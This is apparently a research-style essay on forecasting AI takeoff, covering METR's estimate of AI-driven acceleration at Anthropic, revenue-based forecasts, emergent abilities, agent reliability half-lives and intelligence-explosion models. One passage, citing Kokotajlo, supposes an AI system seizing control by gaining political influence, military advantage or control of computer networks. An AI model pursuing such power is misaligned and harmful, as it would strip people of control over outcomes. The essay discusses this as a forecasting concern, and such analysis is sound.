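Davidson's argument depends on AI having caused the doubling. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading of that figure, Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 instead of 2 without AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Hiring may be one of them. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

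An acceleration could also come from a developer adopting a known method late. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responds to METR's report by comparing developers on the public ECI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Few people credited AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have reached the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

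This explanation fits the timing well. METR's is more complicated, because METR attributes much of the initial acceleration to other factors but most of the current acceleration to AI. For both to be true, either the other factors faded as AI's help grew or the pace rose during the year, and both are possible. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too large to double again, and guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The public scores are too few and too noisy to settle this, so the case for METR's 80% depends mostly on the redacted evidence.

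Experiment compute may also explain part of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Running more experiments takes more compute, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this gave Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to AI's uplift. Counting that expansion separately brings the share due to AI below 50%.

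A rough calculation with the 0.55 exponent gives a similar result. If labour and experiment compute grew by the same extra factor, labour would supply 55% of the increase in orders of magnitude, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The same assumption would also shrink Cotra's estimate, because making efficiency gains two to three times as fast would require only two to three times as much of each input, instead of four to nine times the labour.

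Davidson, by contrast, assumes that only the growth of labour accelerated. Anthropic's figures for experiment compute would help to decide between this view and Tadepalli's. If Tadepalli is right, AI is still partly responsible for the extra compute, since it made the compute worth buying. But the acceleration would then depend on a supply of chips that AI research cannot quickly increase, so it would be weaker evidence of a takeoff driven by software alone.

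Faster-than-expected AI progress is still some evidence for a fast takeoff even if AI did not cause it. Davidson points out that if research labour did not grow much, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would also strengthen the feedback loop once AI supplied the labour.

### Benchmark training and the rest of the field

Some of the acceleration may be in benchmark scores rather than in useful ability. Training aimed at benchmarks contributes to the acceleration only if it has increased, because a constant amount would raise the earlier and later growth rates alike. Anthropic's growing use of reinforcement learning makes an increase plausible. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is uncertain how it relates to broader ability. It also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

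Anthropic is also only one company, and a company recovering from a slow stretch can double its own pace without doubling the frontier's. METR's baseline includes a relatively slow period for Anthropic before late 2025. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI sped up about twofold and led the field, then Anthropic sped up about twofold and caught up, but the frontier did not become four times as fast.

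nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI did after OpenAI accelerated, so the frontier should speed up somewhat as long as Anthropic leads. For forecasting the first Superhuman AI Researcher, the leading company's current rate matters more than the industry average. But the forecaster should compare that rate with the frontier's earlier rate, not with Anthropic's earlier rate.

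### What pace would be enough

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated the company's research. Capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

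Whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research depends on small differences in measurement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

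A pace of 2 is weak evidence of how close a company is to fully automating AI research, because it could occur with people still directing most of the research or with AI doing all of it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. Davidson expects that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop did not accelerate it further.

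The pace also has too little history to extrapolate. A single change from 1 to about 2 could be followed by a constant pace or a continued rise, and METR's data cover only a year since the change. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

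## Revenue and economic growth

Most of the evidence about Anthropic's pace of research is secret, but the company has to publish its revenue now that it sells shares to the public. Revenue also reflects usefulness more directly than a test score, because customers stop paying for AI that doesn't help them. It includes messy, hard-to-check work that benchmark designers leave out, as long as someone pays for it. Outside accountants audit companies' annual accounts, but Anthropic's interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

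Forecasters usually extrapolate annualised revenue (or run rate), which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sells $2 billion of services in a month has annualised revenue of $24 billion. Companies calculate the figure in different ways. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' future use, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

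### Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales

Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year since the start of 2024, though very unevenly. The first four figures in the table come from the investment firm InterCapital, the July figure from The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026), and the October figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

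| Date | Annualised revenue | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | 12 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9 |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 60 |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 6 |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 2.4 |

Monthly figures are noisy. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a "startling one-month surge" in the filing behind the October figure, and a warning in the same filing that growth may slow sharply. Quarterly revenue is steadier but also shows a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144% in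 the second quarter. Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.6-fold a year. A forecaster could therefore put Anthropic's current annual growth at 12-fold based on the year-on-year comparison, 4.6-fold based on the latest quarter, or 2.4-fold based on the last three months of run rates.

OpenAI has grown more slowly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August, roughly double the figure at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). It reached about $50 billion at the end of September and was still about $50 billion two months later.

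Even the companies have struggled to predict their revenue a few months ahead. In October OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*), but by the end of November it was about 20% below its hopes. Anthropic had told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*), and it passed $65 billion.

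The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown more steadily than either company's own. It rose 4.5-fold, from about $29 billion at the end of 2025 to about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's share doubled from about 31% to 62%, so part of its growth probably came from winning business that OpenAI would otherwise have had.

### From index points to revenue

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mentioned Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth only as supporting evidence that the Automated Coder milestone would arrive earlier. By August, the group was using revenue as one of its three methods for forecasting that milestone, alongside time horizon and coding uplift.

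The method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to capability, measured by ECI. The group found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which gives:

revenue = present revenue × 10^(ECI gain / 15)

A gain of 5 points on the index multiplies revenue by 2.2, and a gain of 30 points multiplies it by 100. The group put the index's growth at 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. The group extended this curve and guessed how much a developer would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

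Linking revenue to the index instead of the calendar makes the forecast account for changes in the pace of progress. If a shortage of data centres halved the index's growth to 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow only 3.2-fold. If AI sped up AI research and the index rose 30 points a year, revenue would grow 100-fold. The 100-fold figure is hard to believe because customers could not reorganise their work that quickly.

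The group's members do not expect tenfold growth to last. Their median estimates of the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, revenue at those rates would grow tenfold for about every 18 to 21 points the index gains, instead of every 15.

Anthropic's costs may partly explain the slowdown. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its computing and infrastructure costs rose 3.8-fold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from 50 cents to $1.82, which accounts for about half of the revenue growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If that ratio stopped rising, revenue could grow only as fast as spending on computing, or about fourfold a year.

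The tenfold rate also depends on tracking only Anthropic. OpenAI had the higher revenue at the end of 2025, at about $20 billion. Growth from that figure to Anthropic's $81 billion ten months later is 5.4-fold a year, which is within the group's range. The highest revenue of any company at each date is the appropriate series for forecasting when some company will first reach a revenue threshold.

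The relation between ECI and revenue fits OpenAI poorly. The company's best ECI score rose by about 16 points between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra. The equation predicts nearly 12-fold revenue growth for that rise, but revenue grew about 2.5-fold.

There is no accepted argument for a particular revenue threshold. One could start from programmers' total pay, which would be $1.5 trillion a year if there were 30 million programmers earning $50,000 each (round numbers invented for illustration). AI that could replace all of them might bring in far less, because competition between developers would push its price down towards the cost of running it. It might also bring in more, because AI that capable would be useful in many other jobs. The table shows how long revenue would take to grow from $81 billion to each of three possible thresholds. The last column uses the growth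 rate from July to October 2026.

| Revenue at the milestone | Months at 10× a year | Months at 7× | Months at 5× | Months at 2.4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 7 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| $1 trillion | 13 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| $10 trillion | 25 | 30 | 36 | 66 |

The AI Futures Project is less certain about the threshold for revenue than the one for coding uplift, and it gives uplift the most weight. In August, though, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from extrapolating revenue as from the other two methods.

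### What else moves revenue

Price cuts can lower or raise an AI company's revenue, and neither effect measures a change in what its models can do. Nolan reports that Anthropic lost roughly $600 million to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter. Without that loss, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Price cuts can also raise revenue if customers respond by using much more, and The Straits Times lists them among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery in the same quarter.

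Accounting differences have a larger effect on the level of revenue. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and counts the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that this is why news outlets gave OpenAI's annualised revenue as both $50 billion and $70 billion. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the choice of method matters when comparing the companies. It matters less for a forecast, because a 40% difference in the starting value moves the date by about two and a half months if revenue grows fivefold a year and the forecaster uses the same method throughout.

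The way a company divides its compute could mislead a forecaster more seriously. Ignoring other costs and income, its revenue is:

revenue = total compute × share used to serve customers × revenue per unit of that compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent about 40% of its compute budget on serving customers and the rest on research and development. Raising the customers' share to 80% could double its revenue once, without any improvement in its models. A company close to automating its research might instead cut the customers' share by half, if each chip became more valuable for running AI researchers than for serving customers. Halving revenue would offset about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate, at the time when capability was rising fastest.

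Customers also take time to put a new model to use, though in software this can be quick. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers expanding their use of AI. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that these customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of that increase would probably have happened even if the models had stopped improving.

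A steady adoption lag doesn't change the growth rate of revenue, but it lowers the revenue threshold that marks the arrival of a given capability. If customers take six months to adopt a new model and revenue grows sevenfold a year, a developer's revenue on the day it builds an Automated Coder will be 1/√7, or 38%, of what that capability will eventually earn. A forecaster who sets the threshold by estimating what an Automated Coder would be worth to customers will therefore predict a date six months late. The error is larger if the company uses its best model only internally, because revenue then depends on an older, weaker model.

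A company can also lose sales to a rival even if its models get no worse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and Landymore link OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn to GPT-6.2's poor reception. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models, much of it without a long-term commitment, so Anthropic could lose sales just as quickly. Developers' combined revenue is a better guide than one company's when customers are switching between them, although a price war can depress it too.

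### World output as a measure of takeoff

Some forecasters define takeoff by the growth of the whole economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known such definition in 2018. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. If growth in successive years is 3%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 50% and 100%, output grows 2.3-fold over the four years from 15% to 35%, before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 100%, output rises only 23% in the four years before it doubles, and the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than any growth the world economy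 has seen.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because developers would probably build somewhat weaker AI before they built AI powerful enough to transform the world. The weaker AI would already be very valuable, and competing firms would hurry to use it, so output would accelerate early.

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that economic output is a poor measure of when takeoff happens and how fast it is. In his view, the most important date is the point after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. An AI system, or a group that controls one, could bring about that point by gaining political influence, military advantage or control of computer networks, none of which requires producing many goods first. A company could also automate its own research while factories, hospitals and building sites carried on much as before.

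Whether economic output can provide early warning of AI takeoff depends on whether firms adopt economically valuable AI before AI that can decide the future arrives. If the two are ten years apart, firms will have time to use the weaker systems, and output will rise before the stronger ones arrive. If they are one year apart, as they might be once AI speeds up its own development, much of the economy will not have adopted the weaker systems in time.

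Current revenue makes Kokotajlo's lag plausible for the Automated Coder. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue is about 0.13% of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion. If that revenue grew fivefold a year and all of the increase were additional output, it would add 0.5 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 2.6 in the second and 13 in the third. Revenue understates AI's contribution, since customers usually gain more than they pay and building data centres also adds to output. But if the Automated Coder arrived when the leading developer had revenue of $1 trillion a year, that would still be only about 1% of world output, and economists could easily mistake an effect of that size for an ordinary good year.

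Economists can reply that "transformative" refers to broad economic output. They compare AI with the Industrial Revolution because that changed how much people could produce and how they lived. By that standard, an AI that transforms a few research laboratories but leaves everyone else's work unchanged has not yet transformed the economy. World output also reflects every bottleneck between a capable model and a finished product, including regulation, physical construction and tasks that only people can do. Someone forecasting wages or tax revenue needs to know when those bottlenecks will ease, which the date of the Automated Coder does not show. But output is likely to accelerate too late to give useful warning to someone preparing for the automation of AI research.

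## How smooth trends produce abrupt forecasts

Most of the variables described so far have grown steadily for years at a time, yet forecasters who extend them often predict that AI will go from useful assistant to full replacement within a year or two. They can predict this without expecting the trend to break, because the abruptness often comes from the steps that link the variable to the outcome.

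### Tasks that fail at the first mistake

Suppose an agent must get every step of a task right and cannot correct mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one step's result does not affect the next, then:

chance of success = p^(number of steps)

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
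| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | about 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 693 |

An agent that almost always fails a 500-step task at 99% accuracy per step will usually finish it at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time as ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so it doubles when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, and again when accuracy reaches 99.75%. A chart of single-step accuracy would seem to flatten while task length kept doubling.

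Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning, even the best of the seven they compared fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models that had already made mistakes were more likely to make others, so the formula's assumption of constant reliability was wrong for these models. Reasoning models did not show this decline. DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out four steps in one response, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A new training method can therefore suddenly increase the length of task a model can complete, in addition to the increase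 from small gains compounding.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Before reasoning models existed, researchers were already arguing about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. If abilities appear this way, forecasters cannot predict when they will appear by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

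Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a grader accepts only a perfect five-digit answer, accuracy is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. When they counted wrong digits instead, scores for the same GPT-3 answers improved smoothly with model size. Larger tests also showed that the small models did better than chance, which earlier tests had too few questions to detect. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

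Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that models' prediction error on six emergent tasks fell while accuracy was still near chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because it didn't explain the jumps or help predict the scale at which they would occur.

Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

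Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models from different random starting points and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At some sizes, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, even when scored on a continuous scale. The fraction that had learned it rose gradually with size, so the average score over many models would too, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

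*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links sudden jumps in ability to changes inside small language models. Abilities such as repeating a sequence appeared abruptly during training, at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. They appeared at the same time as new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

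The evidence for real jumps comes largely from small models and narrow skills, so we can infer little from it about how suddenly a frontier model could learn to run a research project. But it does weaken forecasts that predict a particular ability directly from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time.

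### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to METR's time horizons. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. Its success then declines with task length as a radioactive material decays over time:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / time horizon)

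Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon for any required reliability. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% about a seventh, the 99% about a seventieth and the 99.9% about a seven-hundredth. An agent that finishes 40-hour tasks half the time would finish 35-minute tasks 99% of the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 22 months after the 50% horizon does. If they double every seven months, the older rate, the delay is 43 months.

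The prediction for 80% reliability was only roughly right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three times. Both horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, one every 204 days and the other every 207. METR did not have enough data to measure horizons confidently at 95% reliability or above.

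In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate and accepted a new analysis in which agents seemed less likely to fail the further they got. Their success rate would then be higher than the half-life formula predicts on very long tasks, and lower on short ones. Ord also warned that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. That is a difference of 16 months at the recent pace, and much useful work requires 99% reliability.

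The failure rate may only appear to decline. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Average success is 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that gave 72% at one hour would give 7% at eight. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works because the long tasks it finishes are almost all easy. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a mixture like this can produce the same success curve as failure rates that fall within each task.

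Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether an agent's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. The rate seemed to rise for five leading models in the older dataset, but the results from the newer data were less consistent. These conclusions depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that failures on repeated attempts are independent.

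The shape of the curve relating success rate to task length determines how abruptly an agent masters tasks of a given length. Under the half-life formula, success rises from 10% to 90% while the horizon grows 22-fold, which takes 16 months at the recent pace. With the flatter curve that METR's two horizons imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the same rise would take more than three years. But this is an average across tasks, and an agent could learn any one of them much faster.

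### The last tasks to be automated

The work left to people can limit a project's speed until AI does almost all of it. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so a steady rise in s produces a sharp rise in speed as s approaches 1.

Suppose AI's share of research work is 50% today and two forecasters expect it to rise by 10 percentage points a year at first. One extends a straight line, while the other expects an S-curve that slows as the easy tasks run out.

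| Years from now | Share, straight line | Speed-up | Share, S-curve | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 | 69% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 5 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 83% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 100% | no limit | 88% | 8.4 |

After two years, nobody could tell the two curves apart with the measurements that companies now publish. Three years later, one forecast has research running with no human delay, while the other has it running about eight times as fast as it would without AI.

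Even at 100% automation, the speed-up would have a limit, because AI takes time to do its own work. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating 90% of the work gives a speed-up of about 9, automating 99% gives about 50, and automating all of it gives 100. Automating the last 1% therefore doubles the speed. Experiments that take weeks to run would reduce this effect, because they would still delay the project when human work no longer did.

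### When progress speeds itself up

Full automation could also change the trend's growth rate. Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that this loop can be quick because a company can use improved software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

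A minimal model starts from the relation between software efficiency and all the research done so far:

efficiency ∝ (total research)^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If doubling total research doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Now suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount done each month is proportional to efficiency. Combining the two relations gives:

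growth rate of efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. If r is below 1, efficiency still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Tadepalli derives the same threshold in a fuller model that separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability.

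The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Months for 3 doublings | Months for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 22 | 148 |
| 1 | the same | 18 | 60 |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 16 | 35 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 | 20 |

The forecasts differ by at most nine months after three doublings, but by more than ten years after ten doublings. The model describes one possible cause of the shrinking doubling times that some forecasters assume for task length, although they usually choose the amount of shrinkage directly.

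A long, steady record of efficiency gains does not reveal r. While people did nearly all the research, its volume grew because companies hired staff and bought chips, and efficiency could grow steadily whatever the value of r. To estimate r, a researcher also has to know how fast total research grew:

r = log(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / log(yearly growth factor of total research)

If efficiency tripled every year while total research doubled, r is about 1.6 and full automation leads to runaway growth. If total research quadrupled instead, r is about 0.8 and growth fades. The chart of efficiency would be the same straight line in both cases. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, earlier estimates of r used flawed data and models, and experts disagree mainly because they lack strong evidence.

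The condition is harder to meet if experiments need chips that the company doesn't have. With Cotra's equal weighting of labour and experiment compute, quadrupling the number of AI researchers on a fixed supply of chips only doubles the amount of research. In that case r must exceed 2 for growth to run away.

Runaway growth would also eventually stop, since software cannot become infinitely efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates are guesses informed by a model.

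### Straight on one scale, accelerating on another

Whether a trend looks smooth depends partly on its units. The table shows a hypothetical agent whose time horizon quadruples every year and whose failures follow Ord's half-life formula.

| Year | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since the start | Success per hour of work | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.002% |
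| 1 | 4 | 2 | 84% | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 96% | 50% |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 98.9% | 84% |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 99.7% | 96% |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, continues at a constant rate when measured in doublings, and has almost stopped when measured by success per hour. On the 16-hour task, progress starts slowly, jumps and then levels off. Any curve that always rises can be made into a straight line by rescaling the vertical axis in the right way.

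Changing the scale affects which curve a forecaster is inclined to extend, although it does not alter when a given curve reaches a threshold. In year 2, the agent's horizon is 16 hours, up from 4 hours a year earlier. It would reach 100 hours in seven years if it kept growing by 12 hours a year, but in 16 months if it kept quadrupling every year.

The same choice affects tests for acceleration. When Epoch AI compared curves on four measures, it took the logarithm of METR's horizons because this made progress roughly linear. A straight line therefore meant exponential growth in hours, and acceleration meant growth faster than exponential. Epoch did not take the logarithm of the ECI, so acceleration there meant only that the score gained more points each year than the year before.

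*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale for general AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. Benchmarks can likewise rank models fairly reliably without showing how far apart they are. The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape.

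Lewis thinks the gradual linear rise in the ECI and the steep exponential rise in time horizons are essentially the same trend on different scales. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so the exponential rise in horizons may come more from how people do tasks than from AI.

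Treating the length of a model's time horizon as a direct measure of its capability leads to odd conclusions. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so by this measure a single update would be a greater advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

Unlike ECI points, hours, dollars and operations have a meaning outside the chart. Twice as many operations is twice as much arithmetic, though it doesn't necessarily make a model twice as able. An hour of work has a price, but the number of hours a task takes depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. Lewis considers money the least bad measure because what customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement,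 even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is.

Despite these objections, researchers can use an arbitrary scale to estimate dates if they fix it in advance and a straight line on it keeps predicting later values. The length of a takeoff also doesn't depend on the variable's units, because it is the calendar time between two events. The objections apply more strongly to inferring from the shape of a capability curve that takeoff will be gradual or sudden.

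### How jumps average out

Sudden changes in individual abilities can also add up to a gradual change overall. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks, and AI learns each one overnight, at evenly spaced dates over five years. The share of tasks AI can do then rises steadily, by 20 percentage points a year. Pretraining loss is an average over many predictions, so it can likewise fall smoothly while a model acquires particular skills abruptly.

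This argument works best when each task is useful separately. If customers pay for the 100 tasks one by one, revenue also rises gradually. If the job has no value until all 100 are complete, people have to stay involved until AI can do the last task, and AI becomes able to do the job alone all at once. Real work is somewhere in between, since a company can usually sell or use a partly automated process but gains most when nobody has to wait for a person.

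An abrupt change early in the causal chain can also shrink before it reaches the outcome. Cotra estimates, for example, that AI multiplied research labour at Anthropic by about ten but only doubled the company's pace of progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast in 2026, but the ECI showed no comparable break.

Work can also change substantially while a measured trend stays smooth. Lewis thinks coding agents have already transformed software engineering, and some engineers told him they no longer write code by hand. METR's time horizons stayed on trend through that change. One possible reason he gives is that earlier models were already good enough, and products and people's habits took time to catch up.

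Averaging should make takeoff look more gradual in the world economy than inside an AI company. Millions of firms will adopt AI at different times and for different tasks, so one firm's sudden change hardly affects the total. An AI company that automates its own research has far fewer separate changes to average, and the people it still depends on may all be doing the same few tasks.

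## The trade-off between a steady trend and a close link to the outcome

Training compute has a record going back to 2010 and has grown at a fairly steady rate, but estimates of how much transformative AI would need differ by many orders of magnitude. Few forecasters would put the threshold for uplift outside 10 to 100, but they disagree about uplift's current value. This suggests that variables near the start of the causal chain generally have long, well-measured trends but uncertain thresholds, while those near the end have clearer thresholds but short records that are noisy or self-reported.

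The record of uplift is short partly because uplift stays at 1 until AI is good enough to speed somebody up, whereas people can count chips and operations from the first day anyone uses them. Companies could not have built a long one by now, however carefully they had looked.

### How errors carry over to the date

The date formula divides the distance to the threshold, in orders of magnitude or doublings, by the growth rate. An error in any part therefore shifts the date:

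error in date ≈ (threshold error − present-value error − years remaining × growth-rate error) / growth rate

Setting the threshold too high makes the forecast too late, while overestimating the present value or the growth rate makes it too early. The formula is accurate for small errors, but for large ones it is safer to calculate the date twice and compare the results.

If the three errors are independent, their combined effect on the date is the square root of the sum of their squared effects, so it depends mostly on the largest. Errors of 20, 10 and 5 months combine to about 23 months, and eliminating the smallest would only reduce that to about 22.

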